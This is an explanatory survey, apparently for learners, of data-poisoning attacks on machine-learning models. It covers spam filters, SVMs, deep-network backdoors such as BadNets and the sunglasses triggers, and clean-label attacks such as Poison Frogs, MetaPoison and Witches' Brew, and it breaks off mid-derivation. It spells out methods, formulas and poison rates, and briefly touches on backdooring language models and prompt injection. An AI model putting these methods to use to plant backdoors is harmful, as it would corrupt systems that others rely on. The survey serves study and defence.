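# Data poisoning of machine-learning systems, and how it differs in zero-shot learning

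## What are data poisoning and zero-shot learning?

Data poisoning is an attack on the training of a machine-learning system. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone who can add to or alter those examples can therefore change what the finished model does without touching its code. Researchers were already poisoning spam filters in the 2000s, and poisoning has also occurred outside research. Microsoft built its chatbot Tay to learn from the people who talked to it, and it learned to make offensive statements. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) lists Tay among several cases of poisoning in practice. It also reports that most of the research concerns supervised image classifiers, which learn every class from labelled pictures of it.

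In zero-shot learning, a classifier can assign an image to a class without any labelled pictures of that class, because it works from a description instead. A language model can also do a task from a written instruction, with no worked examples.

### The attack in one line

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, define poisoning as follows. The victim has a clean training set X. The attacker slips in a poison set P, so that the victim in fact trains on the union X ∪ P, and the training algorithm T returns a model

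f_θ ← T(X ∪ P),

where θ stands for the weights. Everything the attacker achieves, they achieve through the choice of P. Editing existing examples fits the same scheme, since an edit takes an item out of X and puts an altered one into P.

The poison count is the number of examples in P, and the poison rate is their share of the whole training set. Carlini and Terzis put 300 poisoned images into a set of 3 million, a rate of 0.01%. At a fixed rate, the count grows with the dataset. Some earlier attacks needed about 1% of the training data, and Carlini and Terzis estimate that at such rates an attacker would have to modify a million images in the training set of CLIP, the image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, which they consider unrealistic. In one later experiment, however, a fixed count of about 250 documents was enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes.

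### Attacks that leave the weights alone

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters to make a sound, already trained model err. In the usual formulation, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x, searching for the δ that most increases the model's error without changing any pixel value by more than a small bound ε. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this formulation to CLIP. With ε at 1/255, one step on the 256-level brightness scale, an undefended CLIP model had an average accuracy of 1.0% across 16 image benchmarks. Attribute-based zero-shot classifiers are fragile in a similar way. *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (Peng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows that perturbing an image can change the predicted class by making the model miss a concept that is present or detect one that is absent. These attacks are not poisoning, because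 they leave the model's weights unchanged and the model still treats the unaltered image as it did before.

Prompt injection also happens after training. A developer combines their own instructions with outside text, such as an email or a web page, in a single prompt, and the outside text contains instructions of its own. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a note from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. An NCSC overview lists corruption through training data as a separate risk.

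Poisoning a retrieval store differs from data poisoning, despite the similar name, because it leaves the model unchanged. Many language-model products respond to a question by searching a store of documents and adding the best matches to the prompt. An attacker who plants a document in the store changes the answers, but only until someone deletes the document. Deleting a poisoned training example after training doesn't affect the model, because the example has already changed its weights.

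The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also separates these attacks. According to the OECD's summary, NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers evasion (another name for adversarial examples) and poisoning for predictive systems, and adds prompt injection for generative ones. Slides by NIST's Vassilev place poisoning among training-time attacks and show documents, databases and the web as sources outside the language model.

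*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates poisoning from attacks on the model itself, in which someone tampers directly with its weights or structure. The boundary is less clear for backdoors, because this tampering can also implant one without any poisoned data. Wang and colleagues, for example, implant a backdoor in CLIP with a single computed edit to one layer, as a tripwire that reacts to adversarial examples.

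### What the attacker can do, knows and wants

How alarming a poisoning result is depends on what researchers assume about the attacker. They state these assumptions in a threat model, and Cinà and colleagues organise theirs by the attacker's capability, knowledge and goal.

What an attacker can do depends first on where they enter the training process. A developer may train a model from scratch on data from outside sources, or fine-tune a pretrained model by training it further on a smaller dataset. In both cases the developer runs the training and the attacker can reach only part of the data. A developer who lacks computing power may instead hire a contractor to do all the training. A malicious contractor then controls the whole process, and the customer's only check is to test the accuracy of the returned model.

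Papers on CLIP differ widely in how much control they assume the attacker has. In *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), the attacker injects pairs of images and captions and knows the model's architecture and training settings, but cannot alter the training process. In *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), the attacker also has full control over training. A high success rate for an attacker with that much control is weak evidence about what an outsider who only runs a website could do. Carlini and Terzis assume an attacker closer to that outsider, who can inject a small number of examples but has no control over how others later use the model.

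Zhao and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker changes the labels, the inputs or both. Flipping labels produces dirty-label poison, which a reviewer who looked at the example could spot because the label is wrong. In clean-label poison, the labels look correct to a reviewer. The attacker changes the input too slightly for anyone to notice, so the poison can survive even when the victim's own staff assign the labels. Where the data has captions instead of labels, the caption serves as the label, so a photograph of a dog with a caption about basketball is dirty-label poison.

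In the worst case, the attacker knows the training data, the model and the algorithm. This white-box setting is often unrealistic but is useful for testing defences. A black-box attacker typically collects similar data, trains a surrogate model on it, designs the poison against the surrogate and relies on the poison also working against the victim's model. Cinà and colleagues point out that some attacks also require the attacker to have the exact inputs that the model is meant to get wrong, a requirement that earlier work had left implicit.

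As for what attackers want, the literature recognises three goals:

- An indiscriminate attack aims to lower the model's accuracy in general.
- A targeted attack aims to change the prediction on one or a few chosen inputs, which the attacker does not modify.
- A backdoor attack teaches the model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch on an image or a phrase in a text.

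An indiscriminate attack on a street-sign classifier makes it confuse stop signs with speed-limit signs so often that it is useless. A targeted attack makes it misread one particular photograph of a stop sign. A backdoor makes it misread any stop sign that bears a certain sticker, but leaves it reliable on other signs. Backdoors require more of the attacker, who must usually poison the training data and then get the trigger in front of the finished model. A trigger only superficially resembles an adversarial example, because its effect comes from the poisoned training. The attacker does not always have to add anything to the image. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* uses as its trigger a concept that some images already contain.

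Researchers judge targeted and backdoor attacks by their attack success rate and the model's clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which must not drop noticeably if the attacker hopes to stay hidden. None of Carlini and Terzis's poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy. For targeted attacks, however, they trained 32 models and measured success as the share of models that misclassified the chosen image, so a 40% rate means that the attack works in two out of five training runs. For a backdoor, 40% would normally mean that two in five triggered images fool a given model.

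### Describing a class instead of showing it

In all forms of zero-shot use, someone specifies a new class or task with a description instead of labelled examples. Classes that have labelled training examples are called seen classes. For an unseen class, the model gets only a description, which may be a list of attributes, a vector that represents a word, or a sentence.

The oldest of the three main forms uses attributes. In the standard example, a system learns from photographs of other animals to detect properties such as "striped" and "hooved". Once told that zebras are striped and hooved, it can identify them without a labelled picture of one. *Zero-Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes* (Jayaraman and Grauman, 2014) describes a version with one small classifier for each of M attributes. Each unseen class has a signature, a list of M numbers that are usually 1 for present and 0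 for absent. The system predicts a new image's attributes, then uses them to predict its class. The attribute classifiers are the weak point. A system that has seen only furry brown bears has no good way to learn "furry" and "brown" separately, and errors in detecting an attribute affect every class whose signature relies on it.

Later methods replace the separate detectors with a single score. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, write its simplest form as

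F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y),

where θ(x) is now a vector that represents the image x (not the weights, as above), φ(y) is a vector that represents the description of class y, and W is a matrix that the system learns from seen classes only. The prediction is the class with the highest score. To add an unseen class one supplies its φ(y) and leaves W as it is. Vectors of this kind, which represent an image or a text, are called embeddings. Xian and colleagues also recommend a more realistic test, generalised zero-shot learning, in which a test image may belong to a seen or an unseen class. Models then lean towards the classes they trained on, as Peng and colleagues note.

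CLIP does without attribute lists and takes a text prompt. To tell dogs from cats, in the example from OpenAI's *CLIP*, one checks whether "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat" fits the image better. The ability comes from contrastive pretraining on pictures and accompanying text from the internet. One network turns images into embeddings and another does the same for texts, and training pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together while it pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. At test time the class names go into prompts t₁, t₂ and so on, and the model picks the class

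ĉ = arg max_c cos( f(x), g(t_c) ),

with f the image network and g the text network. The cosine measures the angle between two embeddings and equals 1 when they point the same way. The alternative is a linear probe: keep f fixed and train a simple classifier on its embeddings with labelled images of the classes in question. OpenAI found that such a classifier raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, by almost 10%, though on average it did no better across seven other datasets. A probe needs labelled examples of its classes, so the same pretrained network can serve with them or without them.

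"Zero-shot" has a looser meaning here than in the zebra case. Xian and colleagues say that even pretraining the image network on pictures of the test classes breaks the zero-shot assumption. CLIP would fail that standard, because it was trained on captioned images from the internet, which include many pictures of common classes such as dogs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the CLIP paper, applies the term more broadly, to datasets and tasks for which the model had no specific training. The difference matters for poisoning because a class with no labelled examples may still have thousands of captioned ones that an attacker could add to. It also matters for ordinary performance. CLIP reached only 88% on handwritten digits, which OpenAI attributes to poor generalisation beyond the images in its pretraining data.

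With language models, the description is an instruction, such as "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model of 137 billion parameters on more than 60 datasets rewritten as instructions, a method they call instruction tuning. To test generalisation, they grouped the datasets by type of task and withheld whole groups, so that the tuning data included neither the held-out task nor others of its type. The tuned model outperformed zero-shot GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets. When they repeated the tuning without the instructions, performance on held-out tasks fell substantially, so practice on many tasks does not explain the gain by itself. The gain comes at least partly from a general ability to follow instructions. It also depends on scale, as instruction tuning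 reduced performance on held-out tasks in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

An attacker who wants to corrupt a class in an ordinary classifier can tamper with the images labelled as that class. An unseen class has no such images, which may protect it. But the model's ability to recognise the class comes entirely from parts trained on other data, whether attribute classifiers, a shared embedding space or a general ability to follow instructions, and poisoning that data may still affect the class. The question is which poisoning risks rise or fall when the target has no labelled examples.

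## How can a few bad examples make a model worse overall?

Much of the early work on indiscriminate attacks, which lower a model's overall accuracy, concerned spam filters. These filters keep learning from incoming mail, so anyone can add to their training data by sending mail.

### Spam filters

Many spam filters of the early 2000s worked by counting words. They compared how often each word appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combined the scores of all the words in a new message into the probability that it was spam. In 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on POPFile, one such filter. The first padded spam with random words, in the hope that some would look legitimate. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that this padding helps a filter catch spam, because random dictionary words appear more often in spam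 than in ordinary mail. The second attack sent thousands of messages to one user and tracked which ones got through. It worked, but a spammer targeting millions of addresses would have to send trillions of messages.

These tricks were attempts to get past a filter without changing it, although people called them "Bayesian poisoning". The filter does change if spam full of everyday words reaches the inbox and the user marks it as spam, because it then starts to count those words as evidence of spam. Guillion and Graham-Cumming found that three such corrections were enough to make POPFile reject a harmless email it had previously accepted. They had picked the words with that email in mind, so this was closer to a targeted attack.

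Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, measured the general effect. They added common English words to the spam in a public collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages, then trained a word-counting filter on the result. Precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 0.847 to 0.671. The filter still caught all the spam, but it rejected about 235 legitimate messages, up from about 90. A version that ignored uninformative words did better, though its precision also fell, from 0.945 to 0.845.

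Stern and colleagues doubted that spammers would do this in practice. The attack would need all the big spammers to take part, and any who left out the common words would get more mail delivered than the rest. It would also take a long time to affect a filter that had already learned from plenty of clean mail.

A later attack needed far fewer messages. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the SpamBayes filter on all the mail it receives. Each attack message contained a huge range of ordinary words. The organisation correctly labelled these messages as spam, so a check of the labels would have found no errors. With 101 of them in a training set of 10,000, about 1%, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have had no reason to keep using it.

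That 1% understates the amount of poison, however, because each attack message was very long. Nelson and colleagues point out that when attack messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained over six times as many words as all the original messages combined.

### One well-placed point

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) calculated which example would do the most harm. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Only examples on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary affect where the boundary goes.

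The attacker copies a real example and switches its label to the other class. They train the SVM with this point included, then measure its loss on a separate validation set. The loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. The attacker then computes the gradient, which shows which way to move the point to raise the loss fastest. They move the point a small step in that direction, retrain, and repeat until the loss stops rising.

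Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, from MNIST, a standard image dataset. They trained each SVM on only 100 images. In the runs they illustrate, the error rate was 2–5% with a single mislabelled digit and rose to 15–20% when they optimised that digit. For example, the optimisation straightened the bottom of a 7 until the digit looked more like a 1.

The attacker in this experiment knew the training data exactly, and the training set was tiny. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) held the poison at 3% of the training data and found that the SVM attack became less effective as the dataset grew. Biggio and colleagues therefore showed how much one point can do to a small model, but their result is little evidence of what it can do to a large one. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in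 Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that attackers can most easily reach a model that its owner retrains on data collected while the model is in use.

For a linear SVM, the simplest kind, the possible damage has no upper limit, because an attacker can always do more harm by moving a point further from the real data. So Biggio and colleagues had to limit how far they could move their attack points.

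### Why distance matters

A much simpler classifier shows the effect of distance. It computes the mean of each class and assigns a new point to the class with the nearer mean. Suppose 100 points of class A lie at −1 and 100 points of class B lie at +1. The boundary is halfway between the means, at 0, and the classifier makes no mistakes.

An attacker now adds ten points at +21 and labels them A. They are under 5% of the data, but the new mean of class A is

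(100 × (−1) + 10 × 21) / 110 = 110 / 110 = +1.

Both classes now have the same mean, so the classifier can no longer tell them apart.

Suppose instead that a filter rejects every point beyond 2. The attacker's best option with ten points is to put them all at +2, which moves A's mean to (−100 + 20) / 110, or about −0.73. The boundary moves to about 0.14, and the classifier still gets every original point right. In real data, where classes spread out and overlap, even this shift would cause some errors.

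The filter limits how far each poisoned point can pull the mean, but not how many points the attacker can add. With 200 points at +2, as many as there are clean points in total, A's mean would again reach +1. In this example, the attacker therefore needs twenty times as many poisoned points to get past the filter. Filtering by distance helps most against an attacker who can add only a few examples.

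### The two-level problem

Finding the best poison means solving one optimisation problem inside another. Let L(D, θ) be the loss of a model with weights θ on a dataset D. The attacker wants to solve

max over P of L(V, θ\*), where θ\* minimises L(X ∪ P, θ) over θ.

As before, X is the clean training data and P is the poison, whose size is limited. The victim trains on both at the inner level to get the weights θ\*. The attacker chooses P at the outer level so that those weights do as badly as possible on ordinary test data. Attackers rarely have the victim's test set, so they use their own clean examples, V, instead. Lu and colleagues describe this as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader (here, the attacker) moves first and a follower (the victim) then makes the best response.

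The difficulty is that P affects the outer loss only through training. By the chain rule,

∂L(V, θ\*)/∂P = ∂L(V, θ\*)/∂θ\* · ∂θ\*/∂P.

The first factor is easy to compute. The second is how much the trained weights change when a poisoned example changes slightly. For the class-mean classifier, this follows from the formula for a mean. For an SVM, Biggio and colleagues could derive it exactly, because the SVM's optimal solution shifts smoothly as the poisoned example changes.

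Deep networks have no such shortcut. The exact formula uses the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column for every weight, so a network with 10 million weights needs a matrix with 100 trillion entries. The formula also assumes that training ends at a minimum that shifts smoothly with the data, but a deep network has many minima, and a small change in the data can lead training to a different one. Retraining the network after each adjustment to the poison would avoid the formula, but it would take an enormous amount of computation.

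Researchers therefore use approximations such as back-gradient optimisation, which traces the effect of a poisoned example back through a limited number of training steps. Lu and colleagues ran it against a small convolutional network, the usual type for images, on the full MNIST dataset. The attack took 2,153 hours, about three months, and lowered accuracy by 0.09 percentage points.

In a simpler method, the attacker maximises the same training loss that the victim minimises. But poison that is merely hard to fit can raise that loss without harming predictions on clean data. In the same test, the network's accuracy rose by 0.42 points. Targeted attacks, which have to change only a few predictions, rely on other approximations.

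### Flipped labels and optimised images

Label flipping avoids the optimisation problem because the attacker changes only labels. Random flips take little computation, but according to Cinà and colleagues they can do much less damage than the best choice of flips. Finding that best choice is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general, so attackers use rules of thumb.

Lu and colleagues compared label flipping with their own gradient-based attack, using poison equal to 3% of the training data for each. On MNIST, they flipped labels by changing each digit y to 10 − y, so a 3 became a 7.

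Their gradient-based attack uses a second network, which takes labeled training images and outputs altered images with the same labels. This network first learns to reproduce the originals, which keeps the poison close to real data. Then it takes one step that raises the victim's loss on held-out images, the victim takes 20 training steps on the mix of clean and poisoned data, and the cycle repeats. Each attacking step accounts for how the victim's weights will respond, using an approximation that avoids building the enormous matrix. Finally, the researchers train a new victim from scratch on the clean data and the finished poison, and measure its accuracy on test images.

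They ran both attacks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes:

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop from flipped labels (points) | Drop from gradient-based poison (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35 | 1.52 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04 | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13 | 0.01 | 1.11 |
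| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44 | 0.45 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 0.16 | 5.54 |

Flipped labels barely affected the neural networks. With 3% poison, the gradient-based attack more than doubled the error rate of ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network, from about 5% to about 10.6%, though the network still classified almost nine images in ten correctly. The attack took 162 hours on eight graphics processors and assumed that the attacker knew the training data, the model and the training procedure.

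Other attacks on deep networks change each image only slightly, but they change most or all of the training set. Cinà and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an outsider to have that much access. In 2022 they still saw it as an open question whether indiscriminate attacks could seriously damage deep networks in practice.

Researchers have since continued to work on stronger attacks. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) treats Gradient Canceling as the state of the art. In this method, the attacker starts with a set of bad weights and searches for poison that would make them the best fit to the combined clean and poisoned data. At those weights, the gradients from the poison must cancel those from the clean examples, so that training leaves the weights unchanged.

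### Why random label errors do so little

Random label errors are inconsistent with one another. Suppose 10% of the labels in each class of a ten-class dataset are wrong, and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes. Then 90% of cat pictures are still labeled "cat", and each wrong label appears on only about 1% of them. The best-fitting prediction for a cat picture is still "cat", though perhaps with less confidence.

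Deep networks also have enough capacity to memorise odd examples without doing much worse on ordinary ones, as Zhao and colleagues note. A network can fit one mislabelled cat and still classify similar cats correctly. A linear model is far less able to do this, because adjusting it to fit one mislabelled point shifts the boundary for every other point. This may explain why logistic regression, a linear model, lost 1.52 points when labels were flipped, while the convolutional network lost 0.01 on the same digits.

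Lu and colleagues flipped MNIST labels by a fixed rule, not at random. If anything, a fixed rule should do more harm, because every altered 3 gets the same wrong label. But about 97% of the 3s kept the right label, and the correct labels easily outweighed the wrong ones. If an attacker concentrated the flips in one of ten equal classes, flipping 3% of the data would mislabel 30% of that class. Gradient-based poison is more efficient because the attacker chooses all the examples to push the weights in the same harmful direction.

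### Why victims notice

Developers routinely test a model on examples they kept out of training, which reveals a general loss of accuracy. A company that outsources training can refuse a model with poor accuracy. For this reason, *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that most indiscriminate attacks suit an attacker who supplies data, rather than one who trains the model for the victim.

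A small loss of accuracy is harder to recognise. A developer who has trained on the same data before would notice a drop of five points, but one working with a new dataset may have no clean result to compare with and may blame the difficulty of the task. If the test examples come from the same poisoned source, the measured accuracy may be misleading. An attacker can also make a model worse without making it less accurate. Cinà and colleagues describe "sponge" poisoning, which slows a model's predictions, so the poisoned model can still pass a test that measures only accuracy.

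Attackers sometimes benefit when the damage is noticed. In the attack on SpamBayes, the spammer wants the victim to see that the filter is rejecting legitimate mail and switch it off, so that all the spam reaches the inbox.

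## How can poison change only the predictions an attacker chooses?

Ordinary tests usually reveal an indiscriminate attack but tend to miss backdoors and targeted attacks, because the test images do not contain the backdoor's trigger and are unlikely to include the one image a targeted attacker has picked.

### Stamping a pattern and changing the label

The simplest backdoor needs no optimisation. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied some of the handwritten digits in MNIST and brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy. They labelled the copies with whatever digit they wanted the model to output, added them to the training set and trained a small convolutional network on the result.

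They repeated this for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Across these attacks, the network failed to give the attacker's answer on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and its error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an unpoisoned network's. In a harder version, the trigger made the network classify each digit as the next one up on more than 99% of triggered images. This attack still succeeded when triggered copies made up only 10% of the training set.

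Gu and colleagues then poisoned a detector trained on 8,612 images of American traffic signs so that it would mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs when a trigger was present. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The attack worked on 90% to 94% of stop signs with a trigger, depending on which trigger was used. When the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector identified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

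The attacker in these experiments is a dishonest contractor who does all the training. In some of the digit runs, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings to get the network to fit the poisoned data, an adjustment that someone who only supplies data could not make.

### Why the network learns the trigger

Flipping labels alone barely affects a convolutional network, because correctly labelled examples outweigh the wrong ones. An attacker can avoid this by adding a bright pixel to one corner of some images of a 3 and changing their labels. Gu and colleagues checked that no clean image has a bright pixel in that corner, so no correctly labelled examples counteract the changed labels. The network can fit both the clean 3s and the altered ones only if its prediction depends on the pixel.

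The trigger pixel is also much easier to learn than a digit. It looks the same every time, while handwriting varies from person to person, so a few weights can detect it. Connecting those weights to the attacker's class then lowers the loss on every poisoned example. A feature like this, which predicts the label but is unrelated to the real task, is often called a shortcut.

Gu and colleagues picture a backdoored model as two networks, one that classifies the image and one that detects the trigger and overrides the first. A contractor training the model cannot add a second network, because the customer specifies the architecture, but an ordinary network has enough capacity for both jobs. In the poisoned digit networks, some first-layer filters appeared only to detect the trigger. The sign detector had no such filters, perhaps because stickers appear at many sizes and angles, but three groups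 of neurons in its last convolutional layer were active only when a trigger was present.

Accuracy on clean images stays high because those neurons stay inactive on them and the rest of the network works as usual. But the backdoor can still lower accuracy on some clean images. With the bomb trigger, average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

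The trigger neurons can also survive some retraining. Gu and colleagues took a poisoned detector of American signs, kept its convolutional layers and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. The new model classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger.

### Face recognition and a pair of sunglasses

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers an attacker with far less power, who knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add a few images. In its example, a building admits staff by face recognition, and an insider slips pictures into the training set. The dataset had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

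In one version, the insider takes a photo of their own face, makes five copies with slight random noise and labels them as a colleague who has access. These five copies were enough to make the model recognise the same photo with new noise as the colleague. Since the insider adds no trigger to the input, this is closer to a targeted attack with dirty-label poison than to a backdoor.

To create a backdoor, Chen and colleagues pasted the same purple sunglasses onto 57 pictures of faces and labelled them all as the target person. The model then identified over 90% of test faces with those sunglasses as the target. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reproduced the attack by pasting sunglasses onto the faces of 180 people, and reports a 100% success rate and 97.8% accuracy on unaltered images.

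The overall poison rate makes the attack look more efficient than it is. Fifty-seven poisoned images are less than 0.01% of the dataset, but the average person in it has only about 470 images. If the target were such a person, roughly a tenth of the images labelled as them would be poisoned.

Chen and colleagues also made the trigger fainter. They blended a pattern k into an image x with the formula

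x′ = αk + (1 − α)x,

where α sets how strongly the pattern shows. The attacker can use a small α in the training images, so that reviewers overlook the pattern, and a large one when they use the backdoor. With the sunglasses at α = 0.2 during training, 57 images were again enough for a success rate above 90% with fully visible sunglasses. When they blended a pattern into the whole image, 115 poisoned images gave a success rate above 80%.

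### Triggers without a visible patch

Attackers can use many triggers other than a fixed patch. The overview of backdoors in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes sample-specific triggers, where each image gets a different pattern, and triggers that look like natural reflections. A trigger can also be a physical object next to the subject, or two particular objects that appear together.

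A semantic trigger is a meaningful property of the scene. Published examples include green cars, cars with racing stripes and cars in front of a striped wall. Berta and colleagues define the attack more broadly. The attacker picks a set of natural images that have little to do with the model's task and labels them all as one class, which secretly extends that class. They assume that the model's creator plants the backdoor, because they think an outsider would find it hard to do so by publishing poisoned data, where the images would look out of place.

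Most of these attacks use dirty-label poison, which a reviewer can spot even if the trigger is invisible. Adding a patch to correctly labelled images of dogs does not work well, because the network can already recognise the dogs and learns little from the patch. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways around this. In the clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker first alters each dog image so that a model has trouble recognising the dog, then adds the patch, which becomes the more reliable clue. In the hidden-trigger attack, the training images contain no visible patch. The attacker alters them slightly so that, to the network, they resemble images with the patch, using a technique that researchers first developed for targeted attacks.

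### Poison that collides with its target

A targeted attack is easy if the attacker can mislabel training images. The attacker adds the target image to the training set with the wrong label, and the network memorises it. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) presents a targeted attack that uses correctly labelled images.

Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify a particular photo of a fish, the target t, as a dog. They start from an ordinary photo of a dog, the base b. Let f(x) be the output of the network's second-to-last layer for an image x, a list of numbers that serves as the image's embedding. The last layer classifies the image from these numbers, called features, alone. The attacker looks for the poison image

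p = arg min over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term is small when the network's features for the poison match those of the fish, and the second is small when the poison's pixels match those of the dog. β sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker alternates between a step that brings the features closer to the fish and a step that pulls the pixels back towards the dog. A reviewer sees a dog and labels the image "dog", but the network's features for it are almost the same as those for the fish, which is called a feature collision.

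Suppose the victim fine-tunes only the last layer, which separates the classes with a straight boundary in feature space. The poison starts on the fish side, but it is labeled "dog", so training rotates the boundary until the poison is on the dog side. The nearby fish usually ends up there too. Shafahi and colleagues measured an average rotation of 23 degrees.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a network pretrained on ImageNet, with 900 training images each of dogs and fish. The attack succeeded with a single poisoned image in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. Test accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. However, the last layer had 2,048 weights and 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit any single poison almost regardless of the other images. The researchers say that a 100% success rate is not generally possible.

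The victim is in the same situation as anyone who trains a linear probe, which is common practice. If the pretrained network is public, the attacker can compute f exactly.

The attack is much weaker when all the layers train. The network can then fit the poison by changing its early layers, which moves the poison's features back among those of its own class. Shafahi and colleagues observed this with a poisoned frog image and a target airplane image. The boundary barely moved, and the network still classified the airplane correctly. The small perturbation had exploited a flaw in the network's features, which training on the poison corrected. Training from scratch makes the attack harder still, because each run starts from random weights and produces different features.

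Shafahi and colleagues overlaid the target, at up to 30% opacity, on many different base images to keep the poisons close to it. Fifty such poisons, about 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, made a network misclassify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. They retrained all the network's layers, but started from pretrained weights rather than from scratch.

Feature collision also depends on knowing the victim's network, since a poison that matches the target in one network may not match it in another. To address this, *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) introduced the convex polytope attack. The attacker surrounds the target with several poisons, so that the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features. If a linear classifier puts every poison on the dog side, it must put any weighted average of them there too, so the target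 does not have to match any one poison closely.

### Looking two training steps ahead

The exact way to design a targeted attack is to solve the two-level problem, with the attacker's loss on the target image at the outer level. Earlier approximations traced the effect of the poison back through dozens of training steps or more. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, trace it through just two:

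θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L(X ∪ P, θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L(X ∪ P, θ₁)

Here α is the size of a training step, and ∇L is the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the weights. The attacker then measures how far the model with weights θ₂ is from giving the target the wrong label, and computes how changing each pixel of the poison would bring the model closer to doing so. They adjust the pixels a little and repeat.

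Two steps are a tiny part of a training run that lasts many epochs, or passes through the data. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 networks, each at a different stage of training, and averaged the attacker's loss over all of them. When a network reached the last stage, they restarted it from new random weights. The poison therefore has to push the weights in the right direction at any point in training, and across different networks. They argue that looking more than two steps ahead could even make the poison less effective, because numerical errors build up and the poison fits one training run too closely.

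In the fine-tuning setup from *Poison Frogs!*, the attack succeeded every time with about 25 poisoned images among 50,000. It also worked on networks trained from scratch. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, or 500 images, it succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes, while feature-collision poison never worked. Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that hides its model and training method from users. Poisoning 0.5% of the data gave a success rate of over 15%.

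People could also use this method to submit altered photos of themselves to a face-recognition system so that it later fails to identify them. Huang and colleagues simulated this by poisoning bird images to make models misclassify a particular bird, and airplane images to do the same for a particular airplane. With 10% of the training set poisoned, the models misclassified the bird in 100% of runs and the airplane in 95%.

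### Matching gradients

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to make poison without looking ahead to later training steps. A mislabelled copy of the target would work as poison because its gradient pushes the weights towards the wrong answer. A reviewer would notice that copy, so the attacker instead alters correctly labelled images until their gradients push the weights in the same direction.

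Let g_t be the gradient of the attacker's loss, which is the loss on the target image with the wrong label. Let g_P be the average gradient of the poisoned images with their correct labels. Both include the weights in every layer. The attacker changes the poisoned images, within a limit on how far each pixel may move, to minimise

1 − ⟨g_t, g_P⟩ / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_P‖).

This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so it is 0 when they point the same way. Geiping and colleagues match only the gradients' directions because their sizes vary greatly during training.

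To see why this works, consider a small training step of size α on the poisoned images. It changes the weights from θ to θ − αg_P, and the attacker's loss A becomes approximately

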